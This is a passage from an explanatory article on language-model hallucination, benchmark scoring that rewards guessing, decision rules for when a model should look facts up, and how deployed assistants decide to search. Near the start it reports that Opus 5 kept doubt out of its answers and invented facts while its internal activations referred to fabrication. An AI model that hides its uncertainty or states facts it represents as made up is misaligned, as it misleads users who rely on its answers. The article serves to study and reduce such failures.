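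The two findings are compatible. An unfamiliar program's name, like an invented treaty's, gives the model a clear cue, and in this test the model could read the documentation. The cube puzzle looked like many others. The model still expressed doubt in its reasoning but left it out of the answer. A test of whether a model looks things up would not detect that failure.

Other evidence in the document points to overconfidence. People who tried Opus 5 before its release complained of unsupported claims that the model later retracted. On closed-book questions, its accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was also 6% higher.

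Anthropic also examined the model's activations with a tool that translates them into short English descriptions. It applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of Opus 5. In some, the model was inventing facts, and the descriptions of its activations as it did so referred to fabrication. A model generates these descriptions, so they can be wrong. If they are right in these cases, a better sense of its own limits would not have stopped Opus 5 from making up those facts.

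## Why do models answer when they do not know?

Models sometimes answer despite an internal sign of doubt, so poor self-knowledge can't be the whole reason they guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the habit to two causes. Early training produces a model that fills gaps with plausible text. Later, most of the tests developers use to compare models give more credit for a guess than for "I don't know".

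The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

### Why gaps in the training text become errors

A model can learn falsehoods from the text used for pretraining, the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues show that it would make factual errors even if every sentence in that text were true.

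The proof compares writing an answer with classifying one as true or false. Suppose someone tests a model on a set of statements, half true and half random errors, and counts a statement as accepted if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's error rate when it writes answers is at least roughly twice its error rate when it classifies these statements. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns to classify spellings accurately and rarely misspells words. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never mentioned someone's birthday, the model can do little better than chance when it classifies a proposed date, and nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

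The team estimates how many facts the training text leaves out by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A biologist who has caught many species of butterfly only once can expect there to be many more species still uncaught. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The number of birthdays mentioned once indicates how many others the text never mentioned, even if the model remembers all the ones mentioned once.

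The full result includes some corrections. If s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and N is the number of examples, then with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so the error rate is at least 19% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90 points, so the formula gives no useful lower bound. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, simply rescaling them could improve its predictions.

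The result holds even if the training text often includes "I don't know", because a pretrained model learns to write those words about as often as people did in similar contexts, rather than whenever it lacks the fact.

A program that answered only from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would predict text very poorly. So later training could in principle remove the errors that pretraining leaves.

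Rarity doesn't explain every invented fact either. Published books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on authors' web pages and in other people's references, yet models are notorious for inventing titles. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the team's revised version in the journal Nature, suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

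### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers have many ways to reduce these errors after pretraining, and newer models make fewer of them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist partly because of how benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". On these benchmarks, guessing never scores worse than declining to answer, and even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

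"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades on a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

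| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

Across all questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Counting only the questions each model answered, GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%.

Kalai and colleagues prove mathematically that guessing maximizes the score. Their claim that benchmark scores made today's models guess rests instead on the observation that developers use such scores to choose their data, designs and training methods. This explanation is very plausible, but the team did not test it directly by training two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

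### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

The proposed remedy is to take points away for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt cancels on both sides, which leaves p > t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above t.

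| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer when an error loses 1 or 3 points and decline when it loses 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 instead of 3.) An ordinary accuracy test corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0, where errors lose no points and the model should answer if it has any chance of being right.

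The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Under the 3-point penalty, a model that is 80% sure will answer, because at 80% accuracy it would gain 0.2 points per question on average. If it is right only 60% of the time when it is 80% sure, it will lose 0.6 points per question instead.

Some school exams have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and that the benchmarks people already care about should adopt such penalties. Without a stated penalty, the best amount of guessing depends on a scoring rule that the model has not been given. When the prompt includes the rule, the same model can guess freely on one test and abstain more on another.

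The Nature version tests this on four models with a simple safeguard. Each model answers a SimpleQA question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The published scores imply these changes when nobody told the models how errors would count (the shares of wrong answers may be a point out because of rounding):

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
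|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. But if each error loses 1 point, the safeguard improves every model's score. GPT-5's score rises from 0.05 to 0.28 per question.

Stating the scoring rules also changed how the models behaved without the safeguard. When the prompt said that only right answers would count and asked for a best guess, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been withholding some answers it could get right. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a 1-point penalty, Grok 4's score under that penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But under penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models still answered too often without the safeguard. They scored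 below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### What current models do on closed-book questions

AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test of expert knowledge from Jackson and colleagues, already penalizes errors. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model should expect to gain from answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it answered wrongly, answered in part or declined.

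A model can have the highest main score and still guess often. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its main score was 40, 7 points above the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes the lead mainly to higher accuracy. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 ranked first on the main score and on accuracy, but 15th for avoiding wrong answers.

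Later results from Artificial Analysis make it possible to work out roughly how often each model was wrong, by subtracting the main score from the accuracy:

| Model | Main score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

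Fable 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than Fable 5, and its main score stayed the same. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own tests of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and was right and wrong more often. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. (Anthropic used only the test's public questions, so 0.57 is not comparable with the 43 in the table.) The extra right and wrong answers roughly cancelled out with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, but the newer model would have done clearly worse with a 3-point penalty.

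Opus 5 was also more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated slightly more. Fable 5.2 seems to be an exception to this pattern. Most models score lower on the revised test, yet Fable 5.2 was wrong on only about 12% of the questions. Even so, when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the older version of the test with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. Astra recalled fewer facts than Fable 5.1 but made up for it by guessing less. Artificial Analysis did not list Astra among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which had 65%, so it must have been wrong on no more than about 21% of the questions, against 24% for Fable 5.1.

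Google's Gemini 4 models are far more cautious. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. Its main score is not among the top three, which implies that it got at most about two thirds of the questions right and declined or only partly answered nearly all the rest. With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score −29, worse than if it had declined every question, while Gemini 4 Carbon would stay above zero if it got more than about 27% of the questions right. Which model is most reliable therefore depends on the size of the penalty for errors, though this comparison is rough because a model that knew about the larger penalty might decline more often.

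A model that knows very little can easily have a low hallucination rate. The tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the older test, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate and be useless. OpenAI points out that a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

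Small models aren't always cautious, though. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA". They made up an answer 33.6% of the time. GPT-5-nano and Llama 3.2 3B are both small models, but the first made up answers for only 0.5% of the names and the second for 92%. Every model had the same permission to decline, so the difference must come from the models themselves, most likely from their training. Like the made-up treaties, however, invented names are an easy case.

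### How many right answers is caution worth?

The safeguard experiment shows that critics of error penalties are right to worry about needless refusals. Gemini 3 Pro avoided wrong answers to 19% of the questions but gave up right answers to 10%. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone checking the load limit of a lift should accept it, but someone trying to remember the name of a film would probably rather have a guess, as long as the model labels it as one.

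Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation, so they want tests to state it. But people who use chatbots almost never say how sure they want an answer to be. A model could do well on tests at every stated penalty and still choose the wrong confidence threshold in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how much better each is than the next. Somebody has to decide that, or train the model to infer it from the question.

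Some right answers are lost because the methods for filtering out errors are crude, rather than because of caution itself. A check for agreement, for example, discards some right answers because two answers can disagree when one of them is right. A model that could better judge which answers were right could avoid the same errors and lose fewer right answers.

### Does any of this matter if the model can search?

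Closed-book tests don't let a model look for facts, so its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, whether high or low, doesn't show whether it would search if it could. A model that would invent a birthday without tools might look it up if it had a search engine. Gemini 4 Carbon tends to decline to answer, which would be a nuisance in a product with search if the model stopped there instead of looking for the answer.

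Kalai and colleagues reply that search often reduces hallucination, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds no clear answer. Some answers are not online, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. Search also does little to prevent reasoning errors. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the letter appears only once.

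The reply is convincing about what happens after a failed search, but less so as a defence of using closed-book scores to judge products, because a model's willingness to guess may not predict its willingness to search. On the morning of Maduro's capture, ChatGPT had search available but still answered from memory and denied the news. A closed-book test would have revealed the false answer but not the failure to search.

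### Training on what people prefer

Benchmark scoring may be only part of the incentive, since developers also commonly train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model picks up this bias. Training would then favour a confident tone even if every benchmark penalized errors.

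The evidence on the effects of preference training is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced hallucination, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A bias in the raters could explain this drop in calibration, but so could rewards for correct guesses.

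A model's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but their wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, little better than chance.

Most of the proposed scoring rules classify replies only as right, wrong or declined, so a wrong answer gets the same penalty whether the model presents it as certain or as a guess. Kalai and colleagues call this a deliberate simplification and would like tests that also account for phrases such as "I would guess". Until tests do, a penalty for errors could teach a model to answer fewer questions while sounding just as sure when it is wrong.

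## When is checking worth its cost?

When wrong answers lose points, a model without tools can either answer or decline. A model with a search engine can also look the fact up first. A lookup takes time and money, and the source may be wrong, so it isn't always the best choice. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard way to calculate what a lookup is worth.

### The value of information

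The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out a method for valuing information in 1966. A piece of information is worth the payoff you can expect if you learn it before you decide, minus the payoff you can expect if you decide now. Suppose an employee can buy 10,000 shares at $2 each, and the shares are equally likely to be worth $3 or $1.50. Buying without asking gains $10,000 half the time and loses $5,000 the other half, an average gain of $2,500. An employee who first calls to ask for the valuation buys only if it is $3 and gains $5,000 on average, so the call is worth $2,500.

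If the two possible values were $3 and $7, the call would be worth nothing, because the employee would buy either way. This is why the procedure for finding decisive claims tests whether the answer would change if a claim were false. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of AI agents that work with images, applies Howard's idea to tool calls. On this view, an agent should seek outside evidence only when the expected gain in performance exceeds the cost.

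### Why free evidence can't hurt an ideal reasoner

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a free observation never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected payoff. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should use everything they know about the race rather than one fact, such as who the jockey is. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931.

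The proof is short. Suppose an observation has several possible results. Someone who decides without it has to choose one action for all of them. Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each result, and is still free to choose the same one every time. If P(e) is the probability of result e, and EU(a | e) is the expected payoff of action a given that result, then:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

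The left side is the average payoff from looking first, and the right side is the average payoff from deciding now. They are equal only if a single action is best whatever the result. Because the theorem is about averages, a particular observation can still mislead.

Good's theorem assumes that the reasoner updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff. It also assumes that the observation costs no money, takes no time, loses no other opportunities, and doesn't affect whatever determines the payoff. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Reading a plot summary first is free, but it spoils the novel.

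The theorem also assumes, less obviously, that the reasoner can always tell which result it got. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, imagine a clock with 60 positions and no markings. A glance places the hand only to within one position, so if it points at 53, you can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so your evidence favours "even" when the truth is odd, and likewise "odd" when the truth is even. Suppose you can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or the same for even. You would refuse both bets before looking, but after looking you would buy the wrong one and lose 60 cents. It is controversial whether a glance at a clock really works like this, but the example shows that the theorem depends on the assumption.

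Language models break these assumptions in more ordinary ways. Their searches take time and money, and they may treat whatever they find as true, as ChatGPT did with Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking. Ahmed and Salow cite a result by the economist John Geanakoplos that free evidence can harm someone who takes a signal at face value, forgets or thinks wishfully. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that searching made some answers worse when the model had already done well without it.

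### A rule for looking things up

A simple rule can allow for unreliable sources and for the cost of searching. Suppose a model's answer from memory is right with probability p, and its answer after a lookup is right with probability r. A right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, declining is worth 0, and a lookup costs c points. The expected scores are:

- answer from memory: p − (1 − p)L
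- look it up, then answer: r − (1 − r)L − c
- decline: 0

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that looking it up beats answering from memory when:

(r − p)(1 + L) > c

The factor is 1 + L because a lookup that prevents an error avoids the loss L and gains the point for a right answer. If neither score is above zero, the model should decline to answer. For an answer from memory, this rule sets the same confidence threshold as a test that penalizes errors.

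The table applies the rule to three questions, with r = 0.97 and c = 0.05. The probabilities and costs are invented for illustration.

| Question | p | L | Score from memory | Score after a lookup | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year of the first Moon landing | 0.999 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.89 | Answer from memory |
| Today's exchange rate | 0.05 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.89 | Look it up |
| The dose of a drug | 0.93 | 50 | −2.57 | −0.58 | Decline |

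The exchange rate is an easy case. Looking it up is worthwhile unless the model can recall it correctly at least 94.5% of the time, and the model can't do that because the rate changed this morning, after the model was trained.

Under the rule, the model would skip even a free lookup for the Moon landing, which seems to contradict Good's theorem. This happens because the rule assumes the model copies the source's answer. An ideal reasoner who found a page that gave the year as 1968 would suspect the page and keep 1969. So r, how often the model is right after reading a source, depends on the model's judgement as well as on the source.

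In the drug case, a wrong dose does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good. One lookup cuts the error rate from 7% to 3%. But a 3% chance of losing 50 points is an average loss of 1.5 points, which is more than the right answers gain. With only these three choices, the model should decline.

### When to stop looking

Suppose the model checks a second source, which raises its reliability to 0.995. After subtracting 0.10 for the two lookups, its expected score is 0.995 − 0.005 × 50 − 0.10, or about 0.65, so answering is better than declining. The first lookup is worth making only because a second can follow it, so a model that considered one lookup at a time would stop too soon.

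Another lookup can gain at most what certainty would, which is (1 − q)(1 + L) points if the model's current answer is right with probability q. For the exchange rate after one lookup, the limit is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 points. A second lookup subtracts 0.05 points, so it would have to remove more than five sixths of the remaining errors to be worthwhile. For the dose after two lookups, the limit is 0.005 × 51, or about 0.26 points, so a third lookup is worthwhile if it removes more than about a fifth of the remaining errors.

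A model usually wastes lookups if it fixes their number in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the alternative, sequential testing, during the Second World War, when the US armed forces needed to inspect large batches of supplies. After testing each item, the inspector accepts the batch if the evidence so far has crossed one limit, rejects it if the evidence has crossed the other, and otherwise tests another item. On average, this takes fewer items than an equally reliable test of fixed size.

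The same method works for the drug. Suppose only two doses are plausible, 5 mg and 10 mg, and from memory the model assigns 10 mg a 93% probability. Each source is right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent of the errors of the model and of other sources.

1. If the first source gives 10 mg, the probability of 10 mg rises to 99.8%. Certainty would be worth another 0.12 points, and a second lookup is still worth 0.05.
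2. If the second source also gives 10 mg, the probability rises to 99.99%. Certainty would now add less than 0.01 points, so the model should stop and answer.
3. If the first source gives 5 mg instead, the probability of 10 mg falls to 29%. The model can't safely give either dose, so it should look again or decline.
4. If a second source then gives 10 mg, the two sources cancel out and the probability is back at 93%.

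The model does much better by comparing a source with its memory than by copying the source. With only one lookup, it would score about 0.75 if it answered only when the two matched. It scored −0.58 when it copied the source.

These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent. Two web pages may repeat the same outdated guideline, and the model may have learned the old dose from similar pages. In that case, a second match adds little. *Why Double-Check?* (Woodard, 2022) describes biologists who saw small structures in blood platelets with a light microscope and then confirmed them with an electron microscope. The instruments rely on different physical processes, so they are unlikely to produce the same error. For a drug, the manufacturer's current label is probably a better second source than another website summarizing the same guideline.

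### What a lookup costs

In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) gave a DeepSeek model 400 questions that mostly require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Letting the model search raised its success rate from 69.4% to 73.6%, but also raised the average amount of text it processed per question from 1,069 tokens (short pieces of text) to 6,829. At $1 per million tokens, one of the team's example prices, the extra text costs about 0.6 cents per question, so searching every time is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than about 14 cents. At the team's example value of 20 cents, c would be about 0.03. These figures cover only computation, not the search engine's fee or the user's waiting time.

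Delay can be the biggest drawback of searching, so high stakes are not always a reason to search first. If someone's pan of oil is on fire, a wrong answer could be disastrous, but so could a slow one. Suppose L is 50 and a search would raise the model's reliability from 95% to 99%. The search is worth 0.04 × 51, or about 2 points, so the model should answer at once if the delay would lose 3. Declining to answer is worth less than 0 here, because the fire keeps burning.

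Answering an agent's questions also takes effort from the user. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an agent ask a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of answering it. On a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best confidence thresholds they had hand-tuned for each task. One reason to expect this is that a fixed threshold doesn't account for the stakes.

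A search can also expose private information, because the query goes to another company. Someone who tells an assistant about their bipolar disorder and their employer may not want both in a search log. The model can often avoid this by leaving personal details out of the query, since a search for the side effects of lithium is just as useful without them.

If an action is irreversible, L can be so large that ordinary checking isn't enough, and making an error less harmful can help more than making it less likely. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that nobody needs a folder it is about to delete, and a mistake would lose 1,000 points. Acting on memory scores about −9. A check that makes the agent 99.9% sure still leaves the score slightly below zero. If the agent makes a backup first, a mistake might lose only 5 points, and the score is then 0.89, even if the backup takes off as many points as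 a lookup.

### Do higher stakes change what one knows?

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether the stakes affect what a person knows, or only what the person should do. It centres on two stories that Keith DeRose published in 1992. In the first, a man drives past his bank on a Friday afternoon and sees a long queue. He remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he says he knows it will be open tomorrow and drives home. In the second, he has the same memory, but a large cheque will bounce if he doesn't pay money in before Monday. When his wife points out that banks change their hours, he admits that he doesn't know. Many philosophers judge both remarks to be true, although his evidence is the same in each story.

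DeRose's explanation is a form of contextualism, the view that what "know" means depends on the speaker's situation. In the typical version, the standard for knowing rises with the stakes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*. Jason Stanley argued in 2005 that the stakes for the man himself help determine whether he knows. If people should assert only what they know, then on either view higher stakes raise the standard for saying "The bank is open tomorrow."

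On the opposing view, higher stakes change what the man should do but not what he knows. Brown (2008) argues against theories like Stanley's in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*. Woodard recounts another of Brown's examples, in which a surgeon knows that she has to remove the left kidney but must still check the chart. Critics also object that Stanley's view makes knowledge unstable. On his view, the man could lose his knowledge by writing a cheque and regain it by tearing the cheque up, without learning anything about the bank.

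Defenders can reply that "I know it's open, but I'd better check" sounds odd. Woodard answers that it no longer sounds odd if the speaker adds "just to be sure".

The lookup rule fits the opposing view better because it treats evidence and stakes separately. The model's memory of the dose is right 93% of the time whether a nurse or a quiz writer asks, and only L changes. Separating the two is also more practical for developers, who can measure a model's accuracy without knowing who will rely on it. But the rule doesn't settle when a model may say "I know". The contextualists have a point there, since a nurse who hears those words will probably take them as permission to stop checking.

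In *Checking Again*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2019) describes a person who turns off the stove, looks at the dial, feels the burner, calls a neighbour and then worries about whether the neighbour is trustworthy. Each check may add evidence, but Friedman argues that something is wrong with the person's reasoning as well as their use of time. In her view, checking again means suspending judgement on a question one has already settled. Woodard disagrees, and holds that a person can keep believing something while checking it.

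Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, adds that inquiry requires people to ignore most of the evidence around them. Someone who spends an hour counting the windows of the Chrysler Building has to pass up many other facts about the street. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, responds that norms of inquiry like this one are practical rather than distinctively about knowledge. Either way, a model that follows every interesting link may learn a lot and still fail to answer the question.

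### Where the numbers come from

A model rarely has reliable values for p, r or L, which limits how useful the rule is. Its estimate of p depends on how well it can detect gaps in its knowledge. Estimating r is harder, because the model has to predict what a search will find and how well it will use the results.

Wu and colleagues compared the two problems directly by training probes on six open models. Probes that predicted whether a model needed help, which depends on p, were more accurate than the model's own statements in most cases. Probes that predicted whether a tool would improve the answer, which depends on r − p, were not reliable.

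Models could gain a lot from choosing better when to search. In one of the team's tests, models wrote descriptions of people, places and other subjects taken from real chats. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.85 out of 1 for factual accuracy without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it chose whether to search. Picking the more accurate of the answers with and without search for each subject would have given an average of 0.94, with searches on only 39% of the subjects. Some of that gap is luck, because scores vary from answer to answer, and picking the better of two would raise the average even if search made no difference on average.

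Ning and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by running each question several times with and without search. On a larger set of 1,632 questions, search raised the chance of success by 5.7 percentage points on average. The benefit varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. Predictors trained on earlier questions each explained less than 2% of this variation, and training on up to 1,100 questions from the same model and search engine barely helped. The predictors could be used to identify hard questions, but not to find the hard questions that a search would fix.

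Ordinary use provides little data for learning when checking is worthwhile. *ToolGate* points out that after an agent makes or skips a tool call, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

Estimating these values also takes computation. *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) criticizes earlier methods of choosing which model should answer a question for ignoring this computation. The paper builds on a puzzle from economics in which a person pays to open boxes before choosing one. In the paper's version, the person may also take a box without opening it, much as a model may answer without first checking its confidence.

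Ning and colleagues tested a self-check in which a model answered each question twice from memory and searched only if the answers differed. The answers matched 65% of the time, and skipping those searches saved an average of 3,451 tokens compared with always searching. But the two trial answers used 2,210 tokens, and the success rate fell by 1.9 points. At the team's example prices, searching every time would have been better.

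No experiment on the model can supply L, because it depends on what the person will do with the answer, and users seldom say.

Rough guesses are good enough for many questions, but the rule is least dependable when an error would do the most harm. The model should look up the exchange rate under almost any plausible numbers. The decision about the dose is much more sensitive to them. If one lookup made the model right 98.5% of the time instead of 97%, its score would rise from −0.58 to about 0.19, and it should answer instead of declining. At 97%, the score would be 0.32 if an error lost 20 points instead of 50.

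## How do current assistants decide whether to search?

Developers train the model, give it a search tool and write instructions about when to use it. The model then decides message by message whether to search, and no assistant follows a formula for this. Many of the instructions are public or have leaked. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured what assistants do in practice.

### The written rules

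OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first draft (2024) ranked the possible outcomes when a model is unsure, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. To apply this ranking, a model has to estimate its odds of being right. The ranking also leaves out searching, which could turn a wrong answer into a right one.

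Later versions do mention tools. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a model unsure of a fact should either use its tools to gather more information or make its uncertainty clear. As a rule of thumb, it should express doubt when this would change what the user does, which is close to the test for a decisive claim. The model must decide for itself whether to search or hedge, and how much doubt calls for either.

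According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the document on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Guidance on false premises helps only if the model can tell which premises are false. ChatGPT, for example, rejected a true premise when it denied that US forces had captured Maduro.

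Some of these rules are easier to override than others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a hint in the conversation can change a guideline about style, while only an explicit instruction can change a default such as truthfulness. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists expressing uncertainty among the guidelines that a hint could change in the February 2025 version of the Spec. A user who seemed to want short, punchy replies might therefore have got fewer hedges without asking for fewer.

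OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target that its models don't yet fully meet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured compliance using 596 prompts and an automated grader. GPT-5.3 Instant complied on 84% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts cover only text conversations, and tool use is a planned addition, so these scores are little evidence of whether the models search when they should.

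Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It says Claude should be calibrated, which includes admitting when it lacks knowledge and conveying exactly as much confidence as it has. It also says Claude should seek the truth and examine convenient conclusions at least as critically as inconvenient ones. That advice applies well to searching, because it is convenient for Claude to conclude that it already knows the answer and can skip the search. But the constitution describes a character more than a procedure, and it leaves the decision to search to Claude's judgement.

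System prompts are more specific. People have extracted the system prompts of several OpenAI models and posted them online. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, reprint the search instructions from three of these unofficial copies, reworded into a common format:

| Model | When to search | What the model must judge |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Whenever it is "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is current and complete | How certain it is |
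| GPT-4.1-mini | For fresh, local or little-known information, or when a small mistake would be costly | How costly a mistake would be, and what counts as little-known |
| GPT-5.3-chat | For nine kinds of request, including those about public figures, companies, products, travel, medicine and law | Which kind of request it has received |

The instructions for o4-mini add that it should "err on the side of over-browsing". The instructions for GPT-5.3-chat also list cases where it should not search, such as greetings, creative writing and translating text the user supplied.

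A rule based on topic has an advantage over a rule based on doubt, because models are bad at detecting that they lack a fact about a familiar name. If the rule is to search for anything about a head of state, the model doesn't have to detect the gap. But topic rules can cause needless searches, since any large model can answer many questions about companies and public figures without searching. In practice, however, the model with the longest list of reasons to search searched the least.

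### How often assistants search

European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Amani and colleagues asked users of ChatGPT, Claude, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek to request their chat histories and donate them. They received 171,264 conversations from 613 people.

ChatGPT searched in 6.1% of the exchanges, Grok in 5.6%, DeepSeek in 4.8% and Claude in 2.6%. These are averages over a period in which search rates rose steadily. Models built for reasoning searched more often than others. Questions about travel, shopping and the weather led to the most searches, while questions about programming, mathematics and language led to some of the fewest.

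ChatGPT also searched less often for health questions than for travel questions. This is partly reasonable, because hotel prices change daily while some health facts, such as anatomy, don't. But medical guidelines do change, and errors about health can do far more harm, so ChatGPT probably should have searched for more of the health questions.

The donated conversations can't show which assistant is keenest to search, because people ask different assistants different things. The team therefore sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each company. All were opening messages from ChatGPT conversations, and half of them had originally led ChatGPT to search. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then graded the replies from 1 to 5. Its average grades for factual accuracy were:

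| Model | Prompts it searched for | Grade on those prompts | Same prompts, search off | Prompts it didn't search for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

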